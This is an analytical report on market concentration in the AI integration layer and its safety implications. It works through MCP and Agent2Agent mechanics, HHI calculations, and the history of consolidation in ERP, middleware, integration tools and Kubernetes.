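# Concentration in the AI integration layer and its effect on safety

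## What the AI integration layer is and how its concentration is measured

The AI integration layer is the software between AI models and the systems they act on. A language model on its own only produces text. To change a record in a company's accounts, it needs other software to fetch the record, check whether the company's rules permit the change, and apply it. Four kinds of product do this work: gateways, connectors, orchestration software and agent-management platforms. Companies need these products because they have begun to use agents, which are AI systems that plan and act through tools with limited human involvement.

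Analysts draw the boundaries between layers differently. *Agentic AI Ecosystems* (2026), by the market-research firm IDC, divides the business market into agents, the technology for building and running them, and the underlying infrastructure and security products. Liang's *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) counts seven layers from chips up to applications, with an "orchestrator layer" directly above the agents. The integration layer corresponds roughly to IDC's middle group, plus the security products that check what a running agent does. Nearly everything an agent does to a company's systems passes through this layer, so it is an obvious place to put safety controls, but a fault there can be especially harmful.

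### One request through the layer

Suppose an employee asks an agent to correct an invoice that billed a customer for twelve chairs instead of ten. The company's system of record, the application that holds its authoritative data, is Business Central, Microsoft's accounting and business-management application. The request goes from the agent's orchestration software to the model and back, then through a gateway and a connector to Business Central. An agent-management platform outside this path sets rules for it.

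Orchestration means deciding which agent, model or tool does each step of a task, and passing results between them. Correcting the invoice might involve finding it, checking whether the customer has paid, getting a manager's approval and making the change. The orchestration software may pass a step to another agent, perhaps over Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that agents use to describe themselves and hand tasks to one another. The software can also stop the job. Alenezi (2026), in *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems*, recommends hard limits on an agent's running time, tool calls and spending, and a human approval step for financial transactions.

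Agents commonly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The agent's software requests a list of tools from each connected server and puts the tool descriptions into a prompt with the employee's request. The model only replies with the name of a tool and the values to give it, and the agent's software reads the reply and makes the call. The cycle repeats until the model determines that the request is satisfied. Every control described below operates between the model's reply and the call, and Alenezi would require a policy check at that point for any action that changes something outside the agent.

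A gateway is software that all requests to models or tools pass through, and it can route, log or refuse them. MCP does not require one, and by default each agent connects directly to each tool's server. The gateway that Li and colleagues built at Alibaba Cloud sits between the two. It checks the caller's identity, looks up which tools that identity may use, and signs in to the tool on the caller's behalf. Gateways also help with volume and tracing. When agents call other agents, a single request can trigger hundreds of tool calls within seconds, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Without a central point that assigns one tracking number to the whole chain, investigators are very unlikely to find the call that caused the damage.

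The next component is the connector, software that lets an agent read from or write to a particular application. Microsoft's connector for Business Central is an MCP server. When the employee signs in, Microsoft's identity service issues an access token, a digital credential that lets one program act in another without a password. According to Microsoft, every operation then runs with that employee's identity and permissions, so the audit trail shows who acted. Microsoft's documentation says the connector can only read by default. An administrator has to unblock editing and then, for each type of record, separately allow creation, modification, deletion or actions such as posting a document. If a company never changed those settings, the agent could find the faulty invoice but could not correct it.

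Business Central also applies its own accounting rules. According to Microsoft's *Correct or cancel unpaid sales invoices*, the application corrects a posted invoice by cancelling it, posting a credit memo that voids it and creating a new invoice under a new number. The original is not overwritten, so an auditor can see the whole history. If the customer has already paid any part of the invoice, the application blocks the correction and someone has to create the credit memo by hand. These checks predate agents and would still hold if every product between the model and the ledger failed.

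An agent platform is a product for building, running or managing agents, and an agent-management platform is one type. Microsoft's Agent 365, which went on general sale on May 1, 2026 (Microsoft, 2026), keeps a registry of a company's agents, gives each an identity, restricts what it can reach and records what it does. It also includes a gateway for tools. In the preview version, according to Microsoft's *Agent 365 tooling servers overview*, the gateway traces calls, enforces rate limits and inspects the calls' contents, and an administrator who blocks an MCP server blocks it for every user and agent in the organisation. If the company had connected its accounts this way, an administrator could cut off the invoice agent and all the other agents by blocking one server.

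### Measuring concentration

A market is concentrated when a few suppliers hold most of it. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. With shares in per cent it runs from near 0, for a crowd of tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Take four gateway vendors with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the market:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

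Ten vendors with equal shares give an index of 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring the shares gives large firms disproportionate weight, so the leader in the four-vendor market, with 40 per cent of sales, contributes more than half of the index.

American competition authorities treat a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 1,800 as highly concentrated, under the 2023 merger guidelines reproduced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*. They generally call a market between 1,000 and 1,800 moderately concentrated, according to the department's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024). A merger of firms with percentage shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*. If the 20 and 10 per cent vendors merged, the index would rise by 400 to 3,400. The agencies would presume harm to competition, because the market is above 1,800 and the rise is above 100, though the firms could try to rebut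 that presumption. A merger of two of the ten equal vendors would add 200 points and bring the index to 1,200, too low for the agencies to presume harm on this basis. The leaders of both agencies confirmed in February 2025 that the guidelines remained in effect, despite speculation that the Trump administration would drop them, according to WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025).

With shares written as fractions, the same index is also the probability that two customers picked at random use the same vendor, if each customer uses only one vendor and shares are measured by number of customers. This reading matters more for safety. The probability is 0.30 in the four-vendor market and 0.10 in the ten-vendor market.

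Applying these numbers to agents requires defining the market, because gateways alone will give a different answer from gateways and orchestration software together. It also requires choosing what the shares measure. Revenue is the easiest to find, but a gateway that comes free with a larger product earns no revenue of its own and may still carry most of a company's agent traffic. The 1,800 threshold is a rule of thumb about competition and has no particular meaning for outages or break-ins.

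### Four things that can concentrate

The HHI counts owners. Ownership, code, standards and models can each concentrate while the others stay dispersed.

When one vendor buys another, ownership becomes more concentrated on the day of the deal, though the two products may keep running separate code for years. Code can also be concentrated when ownership is not. Ten independent vendors, each with a tenth of the market, might all build on the same open-source library. The HHI would be 1,000, but a malicious version of the library would reach all ten. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) raises this concern about banks: open-source agent software gives smaller institutions access to the technology, but may raise systemic risk if many of them adopt similar systems.

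MCP is the clearest case of a shared standard under dispersed ownership. *GatewayBench* (2026) compares seven MCP gateways from Amazon Web Services, BerriAI, Lunar.dev and other suppliers. No traffic flows through the standard itself, so whoever maintains it cannot refuse a request. MCP also leaves authorisation entirely to each tool (*Agent-First Tool API*, 2026). Nor is it fully uniform. Li and colleagues count four versions in 13 months and cite evidence that more than half of the client programs on the market worked only with the older of two connection methods. Still, a design mistake in a standard can affect everyone who implements it faithfully.

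Shared models are the hardest to see from outside. Agent platforms from rival vendors may send their prompts to the same model, so a trick that fools one platform's agents will probably fool another's. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds that even several different models can all depend on one cloud provider or one chip supplier.

These kinds of sharing differ more in how much control they give than in how they spread faults. The operator of a gateway or a model can refuse a request immediately, while the maintainers of a library or a standard can only improve the next version and wait for others to adopt it.

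### Control and failure at the same place

A chokepoint is a place that most activity must pass through, so whoever controls it can observe, restrict or stop that activity. The gateway in the invoice example is a chokepoint if the agents have no way around it. A single point of failure is a component whose failure stops or endangers everything that depends on it. Alenezi uses the term for a central orchestrator that directs a team of agents. Chokepoints are often single points of failure, but a library inside every gateway can be a single point of failure even if its maintainers never see any requests. In a correlated failure, many organisations fail at the same time from a shared cause.

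A company can have a chokepoint without a concentrated market. If it runs its own gateway and sets its own rules, it gets most of the benefit described above, and a gateway failure stops only that company. Concentration lets one change reach many companies. A vendor that serves half the market can change a default, revoke a stolen credential or ship a new check for all of those customers, but a bad update or an intruder at that vendor can reach them too. The question is under what conditions the added control outweighs this exposure.

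### Forces for and against consolidation

How pressing that question becomes depends on whether a few vendors do end up with most of the layer. Economic forces push both ways.

A switching cost is what a customer must spend or give up to move to another vendor, and on an agent platform it grows with use. Xie (2026), in *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, lists what builds up: workflows, connectors, permission settings, tests, records of completed tasks, and memory that users have authorised. AI may reduce some of this lock-in. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that lock-in disappears when it consists only of the work of migrating, but lasts when context can't be exported or business partners refuse to move. By that standard, much of what Xie lists seems likely to last.

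Bundling means selling several products as one package. Microsoft's E7 package combines Agent 365 with the Copilot assistant, the E5 office subscription and Entra identity products, as a slide in Microsoft's *Agent 365* shows. An independent vendor then has to persuade buyers to pay for something they already have.

Network effects arise when a product becomes more valuable as others join it. *Delegation Rights* (2026) points to the standard economics of two-sided platforms, in which users and suppliers attract each other. Xie adds an effect specific to agents, which can be inputs to one another's work. If a task needs three agents and each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently, the task succeeds about 73 per cent of the time. If one agent improves to 99 per cent, the task's success rate rises to about 80 per cent, and improving either of the other two now raises it by more than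 before. Developers therefore have a reason to build where good agents already are.

An orchestrator also has an advantage in data. It sees what users ask for, which tools it called and how users reacted, while a tool's supplier sees only the calls to that tool. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) proposes that the larger the orchestrator's share of this information, the more easily it can demote or replace a supplier. *Going Headless?* (2026) notes that the orchestrator need not build a substitute, since it can change which tool its agent tries first. Both arguments are theoretical, and neither paper measures how often this happens.

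Open standards reduce the work of connecting to a rival. Without a standard, linking 20 agent products to 50 tools could take 1,000 adapters (20 × 50). By Li and colleagues' reasoning, an open standard such as MCP cuts this to about 70 pieces of work (20 + 50). But Xie stresses that a common message format does not carry a track record or a user's permissions to a new platform. In Xie's model, a dominant platform does benefit from letting developers take such records with them, because developers who fear a fee rise after they have committed will build less, which hurts the platform.

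Customers can also spread their purchases, and IDC reports that most organisations expect to get agents from several vendors at once. This protects against concentration less than it seems to, because a company with agents from five vendors has more need for a single product to coordinate them. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Who Will Win the Agent Orchestration Layer Battle?*, an analysis for the Futurum Group, concludes that the vendor most willing to treat competitors' agents fairly may end up the most powerful.

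Entering the layer is easy, at least for connector developers. Li and colleagues counted about 10,000 MCP servers published within 13 months. Building a gateway for a whole cloud is harder. Li and colleagues' gateway had to translate between protocol versions and track sessions across many machines, which ordinary web gateways could not do without substantial changes. The pressure to consolidate is strongest in orchestration and agent management, where the records are kept and users focus their attention. The layer could quite easily end up with thousands of connector suppliers and only a handful of companies deciding which connectors agents may use.

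## How business suites, middleware and integration tools consolidated, 1995 to 2025

Three older markets give some idea of how quickly and why vendors of this kind of software combine. Business suites hold a company's records, middleware runs and connects its programs, and integration tools move data between applications from different vendors. In each market, large vendors bought some of the best-known independents. The effect on concentration is harder to determine, mainly because it depends on how one defines the market.

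### Business suites before the Oracle deal

A business suite, or enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, is packaged software that keeps most of an organisation's data in one place, including accounts, payroll, stock and orders, and is usually the system of record. The five largest vendors, SAP, Oracle, PeopleSoft, J.D. Edwards and Baan, took 61 per cent of the industry's revenue in 1998, according to figures from the analysis firm AMR Research in ITWeb's *AMR Research Predicts ERP Market Will Reach $66.6 Billion by 2003* (1999). An earlier AMR forecast for the same year, reported by Tech Monitor, put SAP at about 32 per cent, Oracle at 13, PeopleSoft at 9, and Baan and J.D. Edwards at just under 7 each. The squares of those shares add up to about 1,350, and the hundreds of smaller vendors would have added little. Under today's guidelines, that would count as moderately concentrated.

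AMR Research, an analysis firm, expected the market for enterprise resource planning (ERP) software to quadruple to $66.6 billion by 2003, but it was only $28.8 billion in 2006 (Woodie, 2007, *AMR Research Bullish on ERP Software Market*). Licence sales had already slowed in 1999, when companies were finishing their preparations for the year 2000, and Gartner, another analysis firm, titled its statistics for 2002 "ERP Market Experiences Further Decline".

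Vendors also moved into each other's specialities. PeopleSoft sold mostly human resources software, and most of its customers ran SAP, Oracle or another product for finance and manufacturing, according to Josh Bersin's *Oracle Gains Momentum in the HR Software Market* (2015). When those larger vendors built their own human resources products, PeopleSoft expanded into finance and agreed in June 2003 to buy J.D. Edwards.

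Four days after that announcement, Oracle made a hostile offer for PeopleSoft, worth $5.1 billion according to eWeek's *Oracle Pulls PeopleSoft Shocker* (2003). PeopleSoft's board refused, citing the low price and the risk of an antitrust challenge. The US Department of Justice and ten states sued to stop the deal in February 2004 and lost in September. PeopleSoft rejected five bids before accepting $10.3 billion that December, according to MIT Technology Review's *PeopleSoft Bows to Oracle* (2004). By January 7, 2005, 19 months after the first offer, shareholders had tendered more than 97 per cent of the stock, according to *Lessons Learned from United States v. Oracle Corp* (Rosch, 2012). Rosch was one of Oracle's lead trial lawyers and later a commissioner at the Federal Trade Commission.

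Oracle bid for PeopleSoft mostly to get its customers. Safra Catz, an Oracle executive, testified that the customer base was one of the main reasons for the bid, since it would bring steady revenue and a chance to sell add-on products. Oracle's internal projection cut PeopleSoft's yearly sales and marketing costs from $769 million to $34 million, and its research and development from $467 million to $201 million. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law and Order Thereon*, called the projected savings too speculative to count in Oracle's favour. The projection still shows that Oracle planned to keep PeopleSoft's customers with less than half of its engineering budget.

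### The dispute over the market

The government argued that Oracle, PeopleSoft and SAP were the only vendors of "high function" finance and human resources software, meaning software that could serve very large and complex organisations. It also argued that the relevant market was the United States alone. Its economist, Kenneth Elzinga, counted sales that brought the vendor at least $500,000 in licence revenue. Oracle offered worldwide shares for all finance and human resources software. The same merger looks very different in the two sets of figures (the increases in the index follow from the 2*ab* rule):

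| | Government's market | Oracle's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Finance: Oracle and PeopleSoft combined | 48% | 28.8% |
| Finance: increase in the index | about 1,050 | about 400 |
| Human resources: Oracle and PeopleSoft combined | 68% | 14.3% |
| Human resources: increase in the index | 1,800 | about 70 |

On the government's figures, the concentration index for the finance market rose from about 2,800 to 3,800, and the index for human resources ended higher. (The ruling also gives 2,800 as the starting index for human resources, but shares of 50, 30 and 18 per cent produce an index of about 3,700.) A court that accepted the government's market definition would have presumed the merger illegal.

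The District Court did not accept the Department of Justice's market definition. Elzinga had no measurable test for distinguishing high-function software from the rest, and kept saying that there was "something different" about the three vendors. His count showed no finance sales above $500,000 for Lawson, a smaller vendor, although Lawson's chief executive testified to several. It also included as a human resources sale a deal in which Oracle had given away the human resources licence to sell supply-chain software. About two weeks after suing, the department bought finance software for $24 million from AMS, a vendor it had left out of the market. The court concluded that the market was worldwide and that smaller suites, specialist products and outsourcing firms could not be excluded from it.

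The government had relied heavily on customer testimony. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Post-Trial Brief* (2004) stressed that customers consistently testified they would not switch to other options. The court found them sincere but thought they were describing their preferences rather than what they would do if the price rose. Rosch considers the government's reliance on customers a mistake. He adds that one of his colleagues had privately thought of Oracle's defence as an "eggshell case" until documents revealed that Microsoft had considered buying SAP.

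The ruling did not establish that concentration was low. Even on Oracle's own finance figures, the merger would have raised the index by about 400 points to at least 1,200, and in that range the guidelines of the time offered a safe harbour only for increases of up to 100 points. But the court had widened the market beyond what either side had measured. Because the government bore the burden of proof, the lack of figures for this wider market helped Oracle.

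European officials also allowed the merger, but for different reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 26 October 2004 declaring a concentration to be compatible* (2004) accepted that high-function software was a separate market, but found five more vendors in it: Lawson, Intentia, IFS, QAD and Microsoft. A government economist in the American case had calculated that Oracle's discounts were 9 to 14 percentage points larger when PeopleSoft was competing. But when the Commission ran regressions on four sets of bidding data, the effect of competitors disappeared once it allowed for the size of the deal. It noted that the merger could still be harmful even though the bidding data could not prove it.

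The American court and the Commission both gave some weight to the remaining competitors, but that reasoning has not held up very well. The court expected Microsoft to become a major competitor for large customers, but in 2006 Microsoft had $996 million in ERP revenue, about 3.5 per cent of the market. By then Lawson had bought Intentia, so two of the Commission's five alternatives had become one company.

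### What happened to the shares

Baseline (2006) reports that AMR forecast 2006 shares of 43 per cent for SAP and 23 per cent for Oracle. Estimates for later years come from Gartner, as reported by the Software Strategies Blog, and from Apps Run The World's *Top 100 ERP Vendors in 2012* and its newer ranking (Apps Run The World, 2025). The last column below adds up the squared shares of only the vendors named in each source, so it slightly understates the true index.

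| Year | Source | Market size | SAP | Oracle | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 (forecast) | AMR, in Tech Monitor | $14.8bn | 32% | 13% | 1,350 |
| 2006 (forecast) | AMR, in Baseline | $29bn | 43% | 23% | 2,430 |
| 2012 | Gartner, in Software Strategies Blog | about $24bn | 24.6% | 12.8% | 870 |
| 2012 | Apps Run The World | $36bn | 20.8% | 11.7% | 610 |
| 2019 | Apps Run The World | $94bn | 6.8% | 4.1% | 100 |
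| 2024 | Apps Run The World | $132bn | 6.6% | 6.6% | 150 |

Only rows from the same analyst and the same period are comparable. AMR's two rows suggest that the index rose by about 1,080 points in eight years, a large increase. AMR's later count for 2006 was lower. Woodie gives the two leaders a combined share of 62 per cent, while the revenues in the same article imply 58 per cent. Those shares would put the index at roughly 2,000 to 2,200, which would still make the market highly concentrated by today's threshold.

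SAP's growth, rather than the merger, caused most of the rise. It accounts for about 840 of the 1,080 points and did not involve buying any of the other four leaders. Oracle, PeopleSoft and J.D. Edwards together held 29 per cent of the market in the 1998 forecast and 27 per cent when Oracle made its bid, but the merged company held only 23 per cent in the 2006 forecast. The merger therefore added about 230 points, less than half of what it would have added if Oracle had kept every customer's spending.

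The apparent collapse after 2006 is mostly due to a change of definition. The 2024 ranking includes companies such as IQVIA and FIS Global, which sell to healthcare and banking, and growth at the 3 or 4 per cent a year reported for 2012 could not have taken the market from $36 billion to $94 billion in seven years. Within the newer series, the ten vendors that led in 2024 held 33.9 per cent of revenue that year, up modestly from 28.6 per cent in 2019. Oracle passed SAP in 2024, but it made up much of the gap in 2022, when it acquired the health-records company Cerner and its ERP revenue jumped from $4.4 billion to $7.0 billion.

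New companies also entered the market. Former PeopleSoft executives founded Workday, which sells human resources and finance software over the internet. This new method of delivery probably allowed Workday and others to enter. Revenue from hosted and subscription ERP software rose from $76 million in 2005 to $387 million in 2006. The incumbents responded partly through acquisitions, such as Oracle's 2016 purchase of NetSuite, an early vendor of cloud-based suites.

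### Why customers stay

Switching costs explain why a shrinking customer base was still worth $10.3 billion. The District Court found that licence and maintenance fees were generally only 10 to 15 per cent of what a customer spent on installing and maintaining an ERP system. The rest went on training, consulting and connecting the software to the customer's other systems, and a customer that leaves has to spend most of it again. A 10 per cent increase in the vendor's fees raises the total cost by only 1 to 1.5 per cent, so few customers would leave because of the increase alone.

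The costs of switching suppliers seem to have lasted. Apps Run The World describes SAP customers that have replaced their systems with Oracle's as exceptions. In July 2026 the European Commission made commitments by SAP legally binding, to settle concerns about support for software that customers run on their own servers. The Commission's *Commission accepts binding commitments by SAP to address competition concerns* sets out four practices. SAP stopped customers from ending support for licences they no longer used. It charged customers who left and came back, in some cases as much as if they had never left. It repeatedly extended the initial period in which customers could not cancel. It also required customers to buy the same kind of support from SAP for all their SAP software, so they could not give part of the work to a cheaper firm.

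Under the commitments, customers can split their SAP systems into parts and choose a different support provider for each. They can cancel licences in certain cases, such as insolvency or a failed project for which SAP was responsible. SAP has also waived the fee for returning to its support and capped the back-payments (SAP, 2026). The terms apply worldwide for ten years, and if SAP breaks them, the Commission can fine it up to 10 per cent of its turnover without having to prove an infringement of competition law.

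The Commission's concerns were preliminary, and SAP (2026) maintains that its practices match industry standards. The case concerned support contracts, and the commitments do little to reduce the much larger cost of moving to another suite. Still, other firms offered support for the same software, often on better terms, and the Commission thought SAP's contracts might be keeping customers from switching to those firms. A vendor that can make it costly to change even the support provider has considerable power over products that depend on its records. SAP's 2026 restriction on outside AI agents is a newer use of that power.

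### Middleware and the effect of free software

At the 2004 trial, Oracle also argued that connecting software, which people in the industry already called the "integration layer", would limit what suite vendors could charge. This software supplied services that every application needs, such as security and user directories, and made applications from different vendors easier to combine. In principle, a customer could then buy finance software from one vendor and payroll software from another instead of buying a suite.

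The District Court rejected this argument, although it accepted most of Oracle's others. Connecting software contained no business logic, meaning the rules for running a payroll or closing the accounts, so customers could not buy it in place of a suite. It also joined applications less well than a suite whose parts were already integrated. The court noted that IBM had been selling middleware for nearly twenty years, which made it hard to believe that middleware was about to transform the industry. For agents, this suggests that the mere existence of an independent gateway or set of connectors will not restrain the owners of systems of record. Orchestration may be different, because it can take over some of the decisions previously made within the suite.

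The central middleware product was the application server, which runs a company's own programs and manages their connections to databases and users. A witness at the trial said application servers had existed for seven or eight years, which dates the market to about 1996. IBM's WebSphere and BEA's WebLogic became the leading commercial products, and Oracle also sold one. All three followed a common Java standard, but moving a program from one to another still took some work, though less than moving a company's accounts.

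The common standard also allowed JBoss, a free application server whose developer made its money from support, to compete. Customers who needed only the standard functions no longer had to pay for a licence, so IBM and BEA had to justify their prices with reliability, management tools and links to their other products. This almost certainly pushed prices down, but the size of the effect is uncertain because vendors of business software rarely disclose their discounts.

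Cheap software did not stop the vendors from merging. Red Hat, which sells support for free software, bought the JBoss company in 2006, and Oracle bought BEA in 2008, about 12 years after the market began. Unlike many later deals, the BEA purchase combined two direct competitors, so it must have raised the concentration index for application servers. If Oracle had held 10 per cent of the market and BEA 20, for example, the index would have risen by 400 points. In 2019 IBM, which already owned WebSphere, acquired JBoss by buying Red Hat.

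Free software also distorts measures of concentration. Suppose three paid products split an application server market's revenue 50, 30 and 20, which gives a concentration index of 3,800. If a free product then takes 40 per cent of installations, drawing from the three in proportion to their shares, the index is still 3,800 by revenue but falls to about 2,970 by installations.

### Integration tools

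Integration tools come in several kinds. API management software controls how outside programs call a company's applications, much as a gateway does for agents. Cloud integration services are hosted collections of connectors and workflows that copy data between applications. Robotic process automation operates a program through its screens, as a person would, and is useful for old systems that can't be connected any other way.

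Google bought Apigee, an API management company, in 2016. Salesforce, whose main product holds companies' customer records, bought MuleSoft in 2018 for its API management and cloud integration. It completed its purchase of Informatica, which specialises in moving and cleaning data, in November 2025. In December 2025 IBM agreed to buy Confluent, which sells a commercial version of Kafka, free software that passes streams of events between programs.

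Under the 2*ab* rule, the Apigee and MuleSoft deals hardly moved the index because *a* was close to zero. Google had little API management business before it bought Apigee, and Salesforce had little general-purpose integration business before it bought MuleSoft, so the deals mostly transferred existing market share to new owners. Salesforce's Informatica deal was different because Salesforce by then owned MuleSoft, and both MuleSoft and Informatica sold cloud integration. If each had a tenth of that market, the deal would have added 200 points. The effect of IBM's Confluent deal depends on how the market is defined. IBM had sold software for passing messages between programs for decades, so the deal raises concentration if messages and event streams count as one market, but much less if they do not.

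Acquisitions of independent vendors raised concentration somewhat, but mainly when the same company bought a second one. The owners' names show only the direction of each change, while its size depends on both companies' market shares just before the deal and on how many new vendors were entering in the meantime.

A change of owner can matter even when the HHI does not change, because the index does not account for what else the owner sells. An independent integration company makes money by connecting everyone's products equally well. Once a suite vendor owns it, the same connectors link the suite to its rivals, and the vendor may have reason to make the connectors to its own products better or release them sooner.

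Robotic process automation consolidated less uniformly. Among the leading specialists, UiPath went public in 2021, and the financial software company SS&C bought Blue Prism in 2022. In 2021, Microsoft began giving Windows 10 users a desktop automation tool at no extra charge. Such bundling can shift usage to a large vendor without an acquisition for competition authorities to review.

### Which conditions came first, and which hold for agents

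Growth in business suites slowed before the big deals. Customers also preferred bundles. Oracle's economist estimated that 90 per cent bought several kinds of software together, and AMR's Jim Shepherd said in 2006 that the advocates of suites were "clearly winning" over those who preferred specialist products. Switching costs made existing customers valuable, and Oracle had a large database business to draw on. In AMR's 1998 figures, five vendors held about the same share of the market as two held eight years later.

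Middleware had lower switching costs, a common standard and a free competitor, yet it still consolidated within about 12 years. A standard makes it easier to change vendors, but it also means independent vendors offer less that customers can't get elsewhere, so joining a larger company's bundle becomes more attractive. In integration tools, the acquisitions from Apigee to Confluent spanned nine years and began while demand was still growing. The buyers wanted access to other vendors' systems and didn't need to wait for the market to mature.

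Most of these conditions hold for agents. Switching costs grow with use, Microsoft already sells its agent-management platform in a bundle, the likely acquirers have very large businesses in adjacent markets, and MCP is an open standard. Only slow growth is missing, and the history of integration tools suggests that consolidation doesn't require it. Large vendors are already buying agent companies. If the older markets are a guide, significant consolidation is likely in about a decade, and possibly sooner because the bundles are in place from the start.

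That guess deserves only moderate confidence. These three markets are well known partly because of their large acquisitions, so starting from them will make consolidation look normal. A fair test would also include markets where independents survived under similar conditions. The three cases are also not independent, because Oracle bought both PeopleSoft and BEA, and IBM appears in both middleware and integration tools. The pattern may therefore partly reflect the habits of two companies. The timing also depends on the starting date. Counting from PeopleSoft's founding in 1987 instead of from 1998 would stretch the consolidation of business suites to nearly two decades.

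## Shared open standards: Kubernetes and the Model Context Protocol

Middleware vendors consolidated even though their products followed a common standard. A standard that no vendor owns might work better. The closest precedent is Kubernetes, free software that decides which of an organisation's machines should run which programs. It began in 2014 as one of three main contenders and was the industry's default by 2018. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), written by the lead maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), compares the protocol's stewardship to that of Kubernetes.

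### How Kubernetes displaced its rivals

By 2014 many developers were packaging their programs in containers. A container bundles a program with the files it needs, so the program runs the same way on any machine. A company called Docker had made containers popular, but running hundreds of them across dozens of machines required scheduling software, which picks a machine for each container and restarts containers that crash.

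Docker's scheduler, Swarm, was easy to learn because it worked much like the Docker tools that developers already knew. Mesos was an older scheduler that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had started in 2009, and Twitter used it heavily. It could share machines between containers and other work, such as data analysis, but it needed a second program on top to manage long-running services. Google released Kubernetes in June 2014, drawing on years of experience with its internal scheduler, Borg. An operator describes the desired state, for example five running copies of a program, and Kubernetes keeps comparing that with what is running and corrects any difference.

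Technical merit explains part of the outcome, but ownership probably mattered too. Docker controlled Swarm and sold products built on it, so any other vendor that invested in Swarm would have strengthened a competitor. Google gave up that kind of control over Kubernetes in July 2015, when it released version 1.0 and handed the project to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation. This gave Red Hat and Microsoft, which had joined the project within weeks of its first release, some assurance that Google could not keep the best features for itself. Amazon, Google's largest competitor in cloud computing, joined the foundation in August 2017. Later that year the foundation began certifying products that passed a common set of tests, which discouraged vendors from selling incompatible versions under the same name.

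Neutral ownership alone was not enough. Mesos belonged to a neutral body, the Apache Software Foundation, before Kubernetes existed. But a single start-up, Mesosphere, made the main commercial product based on Mesos, while several large companies had reasons to sell Kubernetes.

Mesosphere added support for Kubernetes in September 2017, and Docker announced its own a month later. Amazon announced a managed Kubernetes service that November, and both Amazon and Microsoft opened theirs to all customers in June 2018. Google had sold one since 2015. In a managed service, the cloud company installs, updates and monitors Kubernetes for the customer. The software itself brings in little revenue. Amazon and Google both charge a standard fee of 10 cents an hour, or about $73 a month, to manage a cluster (a group of machines under one Kubernetes system). The customer also rents the machines, storage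 and network from the same company, which usually make up most of the bill.

Kubernetes's original rivals did much worse. Docker sold its enterprise business in 2019, and Mesosphere renamed itself D2iQ and turned to selling Kubernetes products. This left one code base with many sellers, the largest of which already dominated cloud computing.

### A tool call under MCP

Kubernetes is a program, whereas MCP is a set of rules for messages between programs. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes hosts, clients and servers. The host is the AI application that the employee uses. It starts a separate client to exchange messages with each server. The server offers tools, such as the ones that read and correct invoices in Business Central. The host keeps the full conversation and passes each server only what that server needs. It is also responsible for enforcing security policies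 and getting the user's consent.

The cycle of listing, choosing and calling tools is the one that Li and colleagues described. For the invoice correction, the version of July 2026 sets these rules at each step:

1. When the client asks for the list of tools, the server may tailor it to the caller's permissions, so an employee who can only read invoices need not see the tool that corrects them.
2. Once the model has picked the correction tool and filled in the invoice number and a quantity of ten chairs, the host can show the employee the proposed call and ask for confirmation. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call, but does not require it.
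3. When the client makes the call, the server has to check the inputs before acting.
4. The server returns a result. If Business Central blocks the correction because the customer has already paid, the error can go back to the model, which may try something else. If the server needs more from the employee, its reply lists what is missing, and the client repeats the call with the answers.

If the server requires authorisation, the client must get an access token before any of this. The server rejects the client's first request and directs it to the authorisation server, which might be the company's own sign-in service. The client opens that service in a browser, where the employee signs in and approves the access. The client then receives a one-time code, exchanges it for the token, and attaches the token to every later request. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a server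 to reject any token not issued specifically for it, so a token for the employee's calendar will not give access to the accounts. Tokens also have scopes, which are the kinds of action they permit. If a client with a read-only token tries to correct an invoice, the server should refuse and name the missing scope, and the client can then ask the employee to grant it.

The July 2026 version also simplified the work of gateways. Earlier versions relied on sessions, so a server had to store a client's previous requests, and a gateway had to send each client back to the right machine. According to the release announcement from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, every request now carries all the information needed to process it. The tool's name also appears in the request's header, so a gateway can block the invoice-correction tool without reading the rest of the message. This removes much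 of the difficulty that Li and colleagues encountered at Alibaba Cloud, and should make it easier for new gateway vendors to enter the market. Companies have 12 months to prepare for the change, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*, so these vendors will probably have to support both designs for a while.

SecurityWeek also notes that the new version shifts security work from the protocol to developers and platform operators. For example, a server that has to remember a half-finished correction now gives the model a reference to it, which the model sends back with the next call. The server should check on every call that the caller is entitled to use that reference. If the developer forgets to add this check, one employee could continue another's work.

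### How agents hand work to each other

Suppose the invoice agent needs a delivery company's agent to confirm that only ten chairs arrived. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), the delivery company's agent publishes an agent card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. The invoice agent reads the card, sends a task, and receives progress updates followed by the result, perhaps a copy of the signed delivery note.

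The invoice agent never sees which model, prompts or tools the other agent used. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this lets companies cooperate without exposing their internal systems, but also makes it harder to find faults, verify the work and decide who is liable. Version 1.0 of A2A, released in March 2026, added signed agent cards, whose signatures can prove who issued a card but not that the agent will behave as the card describes.

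### From Anthropic's project to a foundation

David Soria Parra proposed MCP to his colleague Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, and Anthropic announced its release that November in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). Anthropic's competitors adopted MCP quickly. OpenAI announced support in March 2025 and Google in April, and by May Microsoft was adding it to its products.

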